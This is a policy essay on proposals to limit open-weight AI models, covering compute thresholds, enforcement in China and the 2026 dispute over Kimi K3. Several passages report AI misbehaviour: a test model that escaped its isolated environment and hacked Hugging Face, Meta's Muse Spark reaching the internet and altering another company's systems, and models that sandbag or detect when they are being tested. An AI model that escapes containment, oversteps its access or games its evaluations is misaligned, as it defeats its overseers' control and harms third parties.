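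An argument from Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, helps explain this focus. In an August interview summarised in Ashby (2026), *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, he called for making superintelligence illegal worldwide, arguing that it would be an adversary rather than a weapon or tool and would destroy whichever nation built it. The 2023 protesters outside Meta worried about who would get hold of a powerful tool. If Leahy is right, that question hardly matters for superintelligence, because nobody could control it.

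It still matters for weaker models, which people can use as tools and which ControlAI would mostly allow. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI and knows open-weight models well, so he could say more usefully than most campaigners where he thinks the line should be.

He illustrated the danger with a story about a closed model. In his account, OpenAI was testing an AI in an environment isolated from the internet when the AI got stuck on a problem. It found an unknown security flaw, broke out and attacked the hosting site Hugging Face to steal the answers. ControlAI's ban on environmental breakout targets this kind of event. A ban on weight release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running the model on its own machines.

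## Which released models would the proposed limits have covered, and could the limits be enforced?

The limit of 10^25 FLOP, which PauseAI and ControlAI both use, would have covered only one of four prominent open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. It would not have covered Llama 2, which prompted the protest outside Meta, or DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are far stronger. PauseAI's separate capability test would have covered all four except Llama 2. Enforcing any of these limits would require China's cooperation, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest downloadable models.

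### Estimating training compute

Developers don't always publish how much compute they used, but anyone can estimate it from two numbers that they often do publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads during training.

The factor of six comes from counting the operations for each parameter. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation.

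Many recent models are mixtures of experts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones used for a given token, rather than the total. The developer divides much of the network into sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in most of its layers and picks eight at a time, so it uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token.

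Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure, so the formula works well here.

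*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reports using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, which is believable for that hardware. An inspector could run the same check on a developer suspected of under-reporting.

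Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.0 × 10^24.

These estimates leave out failed experiments and any other models the developer learned from. For example, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of one of its R1 models, but the figure for V3 doesn't include R1.

### Four models against the limits

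The table applies PauseAI's three tests from 2024, any one of which would be enough, and ControlAI's threshold for a training licence.

| Model and release date | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^12 parameters? (PauseAI) | Over 10^25 FLOP? (PauseAI and ControlAI) | More capable than GPT-4? (PauseAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
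| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes, by a little |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes, barely | No | Yes |

Llama 2 is far below all of the proposed limits. Meta trained it with about a twelfth of the allowed compute, and it has about a fourteenth of the allowed parameters. Its developers, Touvron and colleagues, describe a "large gap" between it and GPT-4. Llama 2 scored 68.9 on the MMLU exam, while GPT-4 scored 86.4 and did more than twice as well on a coding test. Llama 2 trailed even GPT-3.5 Turbo by a wide margin in a composite of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm.

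PauseAI's ceilings would therefore not have barred Meta from training Llama 2, the model that the 2023 protesters objected to. But every version of Llama 2 has more than one billion parameters, PauseAI's example threshold for requiring approval, so Meta would have needed the agency's permission to train it and again to release it.

The answer for Llama 3.1 405B is less clear than the table suggests. Meta says only that the model is on par with GPT-4, but in its own tests Llama beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of 16 benchmarks. Llama also passed the 86% score on MMLU that PauseAI adopted as its standard in 2025. The compute limit would have covered it anyway.

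Kimi K2 shows that the parameter ceiling has little to do with how much compute a model took to train or how dangerous it is. It has about 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but Moonshot used slightly less compute to train it. Moonshot could probably have kept the model under a trillion parameters by leaving out about 15 of the 384 experts in each layer, which would hardly have changed what it can do.

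Its successor, Kimi K3, would be much harder to keep under that ceiling because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, ranks K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. Even so, K3 may have exceeded the compute limit only slightly, or not at all. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have reached 10^25 FLOP by training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than it used for K2.

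### Capable models now need less compute

DeepSeek released V3 five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The two models scored about the same on MMLU, but DeepSeek had used less than a tenth of the compute. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's final training run would have cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

SKT, a South Korean telecoms company, has since trained a model with half as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. SKT reports that it is competitive with leading open-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters that came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks against four other recent open-weight models. Its developers would have had to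 train it on more than 70 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Moonshot's experiments help explain the savings. When the company increased the total number of experts but kept the number in use fixed, its models learned more from the same compute. A model that used one in eight of its experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as a model that used one in 48 to reach the same accuracy in predicting text.

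Better training data also helped. Moonshot had a language model rewrite passages in different styles. An early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a text answered 28.9% of questions correctly on a factual quiz, compared with 23.8% for a version trained ten times on the original. Such methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance, and a limit on FLOP doesn't otherwise account for them.

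Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. This improves the answers but adds nothing to the training total.

ControlAI's answer is that its proposed AI Security Board could change the thresholds. The board could lower the compute limit, but the limit would soon cover models that nobody worries about. Qwen3-8B, for instance, is small enough to run on a good laptop. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which by *UberWeb*'s calculation took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about the same as SKT's much larger model, so a limit low enough to cover SKT's model would also cover Qwen3-8B.

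PauseAI's capability test is better suited to efficient models because it covers them directly. The test depends on predicting capabilities before training, and developers have become better at this. The K2-Horizon team chose its training data by predicting how models trained on different mixtures would score at full scale. A regulator could ask for such forecasts before approving a training run.

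But the forecasts would come from companies that want a low number. A finished model may also do badly on a test on purpose (called sandbagging), a problem Giftson T raised in a critique of "A Narrow Path". The regulator would need to run some of the predictions itself and compare them with the finished model's results, so that developers who forecast too low would face more scrutiny next time.

ControlAI's American brief mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside compute thresholds, so ControlAI may intend something similar, but it gives a number only for compute. A licensing regime that used only that number would miss DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, though ControlAI's prohibitions on particular capabilities would still apply to them.

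### New abilities from old weights

A regulator that tests a model before release learns what people can do with it at that time. They may be able to do more later, because researchers keep finding new ways to train and use existing models.

Llama 3.1 405B could be given an ability after its release that no test in 2024 would have measured. When Meta released the model in July 2024, almost nobody outside the leading companies knew how to train a model to work through hard problems in long chains of reasoning. In February 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples for teaching this. Anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could then fine-tune it to reason at length, for a tiny fraction of what Meta had spent.

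DeepSeek reported that all of V3's post-training, the further training that follows the main run, took 5,000 chip-hours. That was under 0.2% of the total, and renting the chips would have cost about $10,000. It included the stage that transferred reasoning skills from R1 to V3. A developer without a model like R1 to learn from would have paid more, but DeepSeek has since published R1's weights as well, so others can now use it as a teacher.

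The best argument for keeping a compute limit, despite its faults, is that people may invent new methods for drawing more ability out of a model. Nobody can predict those methods, but a model that took an enormous amount of training probably has more for them to draw out. A compute limit would let a regulator hold back a very large model even if it passed every evaluation. PauseAI is right to make each of its criteria sufficient on its own, because the capability criterion covers efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and the compute limit covers large ones whose abilities may not have emerged yet.

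A model could still pass both tests and become dangerous later. Testers can reduce that risk by fine-tuning the model with the best available methods before they approve its release. They would also have to leave a safety margin for methods that don't exist yet, and PauseAI hasn't proposed how large it should be.

### Copies already in circulation

If every government adopted PauseAI's ceilings tomorrow, people would still have their copies of all four models in the table, and of many stronger ones. Some of these are already useful to attackers. One is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group Epoch AI's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

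Campaigners can reply that a ban would still stop the supply of better models. Old weights don't improve unless somebody works on them, and defenders would have time to prepare for a fixed set of abilities.

Hardware requirements strengthen that reply for the largest models. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which rules out most private users. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A user who can't run K3 today might be able to run an equally capable model in 2027.

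But that user would depend on a company to train the smaller model. The 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for training would take one chip 318 years. Training even Qwen3-8B at the same speed would take one chip about 165 years. No one will do this at home, so a ban on training could stop most new small models as well as large ones if governments could find the data centres.

The effect of a ban would depend heavily on its timing. One in September 2023 would have left the public with Llama 2, while one in December 2026 would leave it with models that rival the best closed systems of a few months earlier, and with whatever people later learn to do with them.

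### How far behind are open-weight models?

The size of the gap determines how much a country could achieve by acting alone. It also determines how much warning governments get after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before anyone can download one that has it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

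Kimi K3.1 Pro was even closer when it first appeared in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The weights were not yet available to download, but Moonshot promised to release them by 4 November.

Other measures give longer gaps. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months, and its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

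*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can train for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. The three-month figures may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag, and the six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity is probably more relevant to concerns about misuse.

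Even ten months is a short time to negotiate a treaty. If governments waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before they began talks, they would almost certainly finish too late to stop the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. This supports the campaigners' view that the rules should come first, but it also means asking governments to act on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

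The gap is a bigger problem for unilateral action. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI urged individual countries to pause immediately, and especially the United States or California, which it called home to "virtually all leading AI companies". DeepSeek released V3 less than three months later. If American companies stopped today and Chinese ones kept up their pace, Chinese open-weight models would match the best American ones in three to ten months.

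That estimate may be too pessimistic, because open-weight developers probably keep their pace partly by following American companies. They can copy published ideas and train their models on the answers of closed ones. They might slow down if they had nobody to follow, but basing a policy on this would be risky.

A US-only ban on releasing weights would achieve even less. The strongest model it could have stopped in early December was Ergo, and the public would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 84 days ahead.

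### Could a treaty work in China?

PauseAI wants a treaty because it accepts that countries and companies won't give up a competitive advantage for long if their rivals carry on. The objection that an American law wouldn't bind DeepSeek therefore doesn't refute its proposal. Whether China would comply with a treaty, and how anyone would know, are harder questions.

PauseAI lists many ways to check compliance with limits. Inspectors could visit data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Governments could track chips, monitor electricity use, follow payments and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks global oversight is possible because the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised.

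DeepSeek-V3 would have been a fairly easy case for such inspectors. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips for just under two months, at an average of about 7 × 10^17 operations per second, seven times the speed at which ControlAI's compute licence would apply. The regulator would therefore have known about the chips, even though the model would not have needed a training licence.

A more careful developer could also stay below the compute limit. A data centre running at just under 10^17 operations per second could have trained SKT's model in a little over six months. Data centres don't reach their rated speed, so if the limit applied to rated speed, training might take three times as long. A developer could still do it by waiting or by using several small sites.

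Politics may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Giftson T wrote the critique for Apart Research's June 2025 policy sprint, where another participant examined how ControlAI's plan would work in China and concluded that it assumed a kind of government China doesn't have.

"A Narrow Path" calls for national regulators that are adequately independent of political decision-making. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party, so the participant expected officials to press them to overlook occasional large training runs or doctored tests until a company was close to superintelligence. The participant suggested China's civil nuclear industry as a more realistic model, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites there alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent.

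Local officials might also protect companies that bring their region money and prestige. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

AI companies already enjoy some official favour. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) publicised Kimi K3 two days after Moonshot launched it. Cities often promote local companies, so this is weak evidence that Beijing would help one evade a ban on releasing such models. It does show that a ban would take away something the city is proud of.

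The participant also worried that a laboratory could train several models below the threshold and merge them into a much stronger one after the audit. A treaty could partly address this by counting the compute used to train all the merged models. Inspectors would then need reliable records of every training run, so Chinese data centres and chipmakers would have to keep them.

China's progress with its own chips may make the limits harder to enforce. Moonshot tested some of K3's software on chips from Nvidia and an unnamed alternative vendor. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* presents the model as an example of China working around American limits on computing power. If Chinese factories supply more of the chips, foreign governments will have fewer places to count them, and inspectors will need access to the factories. Giftson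 T recommended oversight that starts with chip manufacturing.

A country that makes its own chips also has less to lose by leaving the treaty. "A Narrow Path" deals with defection in its second phase, after countries have adopted the first restrictions. Both sprint participants thought that was too late, or at least that the plan gave states too few reasons to join. Possible incentives include access to advanced chips with built-in controls, a share of the profits from safe AI, and sanctions on countries that stay out.

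These objections don't show that a treaty with China is impossible, and the participant who raised most of them warned against concluding that. The same participant thought the United States and its leading AI companies might currently be the bigger obstacle. The United States is also more self-sufficient in AI than China, so by the same reasoning it has less to lose by walking away.

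## What part did the campaigners play in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models?

The campaigners played almost no part in the dispute. It began in July 2026, when a Chinese company introduced an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and officials in Washington talked about restricting such models. Technology companies objected, arguing mostly with those officials and with Anthropic. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI don't seem to have taken a public side, even though the limits in PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have barred anyone from training the Chinese model.

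### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. On its Kimi site, the company called it the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, because K3 seemed to rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. K3 was probably less capable than it first seemed. Moonshot later published the weights, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that an independent British test had found K3 far behind frontier models at hacking.

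According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now said that the White House could impose sanctions. The officials' main complaint was distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The complaint would not have applied to a Chinese company that built an equally dangerous model without copying.

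But the administration was divided. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in a post that K3 showed why America should regulate its own developers less. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block the release of any frontier model that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted Sacks's post as a direct response to that proposal, since Chinese developers would not be subject to such a rule.

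### The industry letter of 24 July

On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) took this as opposition to a ban, although he avoided saying so outright. On 24 July 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

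The letter, which Microsoft helped to organise, opens with an economic case. The signers argued that start-ups and universities could build on open-weight models without paying frontier prices, and that customers who ran their own models would not be locked in to one supplier. They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders may not notice when one fails, and because a single failure could do widespread damage in a country that depends on only a few of them. They wanted the government to give researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

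They conceded the fact at the centre of the 2023 protest outside Meta, writing that a developer no longer controls a model's weights after releasing them and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is hard to reconcile with the concession, because if nobody can take a model back, a rule that applies only after it has done demonstrable harm can only restrict later models.

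The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. This position addressed the administration's actual complaint. It also suited the many signers who build on other people's models, and Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs them.

Smaller companies had the most to lose. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, did not sign the letter at first but did so over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support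 open-weight AI ban* reports that Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei answered on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the terrorists and criminal hackers he was worried about, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

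His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. His second fear was misuse by criminals, and he agreed that open weights may increase that risk.

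He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, to crack down on large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part. He thought China might agree to, at least to prevent biological weapons.

The writer Mike Masnick was unconvinced, and the headline of his Techdirt reply on open weights said that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The headline is unfair to the testing proposal, which would exempt weak models altogether. But a mandatory test means little if a developer can fail it and publish anyway, so Amodei's position does imply a ban on releasing some models. How many depends on how quickly open-weight models become dangerous. Scott Alexander's essay on the dispute noted that the industry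 expected them to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei had left readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, attacked the idea of control itself in Tech Policy Press, arguing that a company can revoke access only for its own customers and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. This is a good argument about models that are already public, but it is weaker for a model whose weights have never left the developer's servers, because an attacker must then become a customer or steal the weights to use it.

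On weight release, Amodei's position is close to PauseAI's. PauseAI says on its regulation page that governments should not allow the open-sourcing of models with dangerous capabilities, and Amodei would use tests to determine which models those are. The two disagree about whether anyone should train the next frontier model.

### From August to the House report

The companies seem to have got most of what they wanted. By mid-August the administration had a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release, but it apparently left out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gave part of the credit for this to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

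Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposed a general ban but thought the exemption made no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 and nobody could recall 1.2 once its weights were public.

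He also argued that governments could enforce a ban on particular models that failed their tests. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A determined attacker would still find a copy, but MacCarthy compared such a ban to gun control, which he thinks has made the public safer even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison fits ordinary fraud better than a pandemic, which a single copy in the wrong hands could be enough to cause.

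Congress, meanwhile, treated the issue as a contest with China. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, after an investigation they had started in April, three months before K3. They compared the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

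The chairs also made a safety argument in House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They wrote that a new model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

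The chairs' remedies were mostly about where models come from. In their report, they cautioned American firms against using Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But their first recommendation, headed "Build the American Alternative", was for more competitive American open-weight models. In 2023 Elmore's group had asked the leading American publisher of weights to stop, but by the end of 2026 even the legislators most alarmed by open-weight models wanted American companies to publish better ones.

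### What the campaign groups said

There is no known statement by PauseAI, PauseAI US or ControlAI about Kimi K3, the proposed sanctions or the industry letter. It is not known whether Stop AI commented. Its proposal already included a call for governments to ban the "open-source proliferation" of large models, so it had less need than the others to work out a position.

On 20 August, while the dispute over open weights was still going on, Bilge and Andrea Miotti published a post about OpenAI's preparedness team on ControlAI's blog. They discussed the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Some of those models were still in training, they wrote, so the danger can begin before a company releases a model.

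They also argued that testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot show that it lacks one, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. They did not apply this argument to open weights, but it is an objection to Amodei's third measure. The objection is stronger for downloadable models than for the closed models they were discussing, because a developer that later discovers a missed ability cannot withdraw the copies.

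On 23 September, Time magazine published Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Before the dispute began, PauseAI's newsletter was covering other news. Its directory entry on Reletter lists issues about Anthropic's call for a way to pause AI development and about an encyclical in which Pope Leo called for strict legal limits on AI.

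On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to help create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Of the events in July, this came closest to the groups' own demands, though it had little to do with weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company had just signed the letter defending open weights, said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the request. Amodei signed it. Chief executives on both sides of the argument about open weights could therefore support the same step towards a pause, which gave pause campaigners good reason not to take a side in it.

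There is an argument that people who want to slow AI down should welcome open-weight models. An essay on Kimi K3 in the newsletter Interconnects quotes Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and personally supports open models, calling them "inherently decelerationist". The essay's point is that if cheap downloads take customers from the leading companies, those companies presumably have less money for the next enormous training run. But a company that sees a rival three months behind may decide to hurry. None of the four groups seems to have argued either side.

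### Who accused the pause movement?

Most of the named accusers in July, including Sacks and Masnick, were talking about Anthropic. Alexander reported that some supporters of open weights, whom he didn't name, suspected a looser group of AI safety advocates, effective altruists, rationalists and pause activists. He thought the suspicion was reasonable because these people worry about control, and nobody can permanently control a model that anyone may retrain.

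Before the 2026 dispute, Jeffries had already accused activists and large companies of wanting to make open-source AI illegal, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, an undated essay whose references point to 2023. He blamed the effective altruism movement, "AI Doomsday cultists" and the founder of Inflection AI, a company that trained its own models. His main example among the activists was the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who by his account put the chance of AI killing everyone at 95% and wanted all AI research stopped. That position covers closed research too, so it doesn't show a particular hostility to open models.

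Jeffries could have found better evidence. The protesters outside Meta did want to stop the public from downloading the company's future models, and Stop AI later proposed a ban in writing. An accuser in 2026 could also have pointed out that K3 is far over PauseAI's parameter ceiling. The accusation would then have been right about the effect of PauseAI's policy but misleading about its aim, since PauseAI would have stopped the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT on the same grounds.

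### Scott Alexander's case for staying out

In the August essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered the suspicion by saying that most AI safety organisations were neutral, that none he knew of made the issue central, and that any harm to open weights was a side effect of other policies. He admitted he might not know the whole field and asked readers to correct him.

He was right about emphasis in 2026, but "neutral" is too generous to PauseAI and Stop AI, which have both written that governments should forbid some releases. Stop AI makes this a separate demand rather than a side effect of another, though it is one of many. ControlAI fits the description best, because its proposed rules would make it very hard to publish a powerful model, but it has never presented that as their purpose.

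The 2023 protest is the obvious exception, since it was entirely about weight release. PauseAI had not organised it, and it doesn't refute a claim about what organisations were doing three years later. But it gave supporters of open weights who remembered the banner a reason to be suspicious, which Alexander's essay leaves out.

Alexander also set a standard that the groups have not met. He thought safety advocates should feel free to support good policies that damage open weights, as long as they "honestly admit the incidental damage". ControlAI's American brief for legislators doesn't mention publishing weights, and PauseAI's FAQ doesn't discuss it. A legislator who reads only those documents could support the policies without learning how they would affect open-weight models.

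He advised campaigners to stay out of the fight because, he argued, people hate to prepare for a disaster but will accept almost any restriction after the first small one. In his view, campaigners have a limited supply of goodwill and should use it only on dangers where the first small disaster would come too late. He counts a hostile superintelligence among these dangers because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He excludes criminals with open-weight models because he expects a country to survive their first attacks.

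He also thought the supporters of open weights were so strong and so certain they were right that opposing them early would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". The events of that summer support him. The letter gained more than 270 signers in ten days, and open models apparently stayed out of the federal review. Campaigners might have found allies among the officials who wanted sanctions, but those officials mainly wanted to keep Chinese models out of American companies, which would have left the weights on the internet for everyone else.

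### Would a warning come in time?

Alexander himself raised the best objection, that the first biological attack made with AI could itself be the catastrophe. He thought this unlikely because better AI should make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and because hacking alone should frighten governments into acting.

A ban that follows a wave of hacking does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, so the second reason holds only if the wave comes before anyone publishes a model that could help kill millions. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked, so the test shows that the model's refusals were gone, but not how much useful information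 it could provide.

Alexander also relied on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to see a danger and prepare for it. That estimate has held up fairly well for hacking, though the lead doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time. The House chairs wrote that the assumption no longer holds in cybersecurity, but their own comparison of Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview implies a gap of about five months, and Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven.

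The hacking may already have begun. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days. The House chairs cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This looks like the kind of early shock Alexander was waiting for, less than two months after he wrote. The chairs called it an early warning and asked for restrictions on Chinese models and more American open weights, whereas Alexander had predicted panic and a general ban.

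One episode abroad, with no known deaths, is a weak test of his theory, and a worse attack on American banks might produce the reaction he expects. But his plan depends on governments responding to a shock by restricting open weights in general, and in November the two chairs treated this one mainly as a reason to buy American.

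## What did the campaigners change?

There is no good evidence that the campaigners changed any company's or government's policy on weight release. Meta has become choosier about which weights it publishes, but the change came almost two years after the protest outside its office, and Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for it were largely commercial. The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided to wait. Voters were already wary of publishing powerful models before the protest. ControlAI has won visible support from politicians for rules on the most powerful AI systems in general, but not for keeping weights private.

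### Meta after the protest

For nearly two years Meta kept releasing model weights, although the protesters had asked it to stop. On 23 July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 45 times as much compute to train as the largest Llama 2. Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, called it the first "frontier-level" open source model. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025.

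Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, also quotes his business argument that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models and so lost no revenue by giving Llama away. On a podcast that year, he acknowledged that a significant change in what models could do might make it unsafe to publish them. He had in effect accepted the protesters' principle for some future model, though he rejected it for Meta's existing ones.

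The protesters can't claim much credit for that concession. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had written to Meta with a similar concern before the protest, and they had far more power over the company than the 25 protesters did.

Other executives barely engaged with the subject. In December 2024, after reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a model for military use, someone asked Manohar Paluri about safety at the Fortune conference where he called closing off AI "ridiculous". *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'* (Hays, 2024) reports that he talked about the benefits of openness instead of addressing the question. He considered wide distribution one of four things every successful model needs, along with talent, data and computing power.

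### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

Zuckerberg's tone changed on 30 July 2025, when he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public statement from Meta, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. No other statement by Meta comes as close to the protesters' position.

An analyst from JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg about it on an investor call the same day. According to Meta's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he answered that his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had always published some models and kept others. He then raised two commercial considerations, that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use and that Meta had to ask whether sharing them was really "primarily helping competitors". After these, he mentioned safety as a concern that would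 arise as companies approached real superintelligence.

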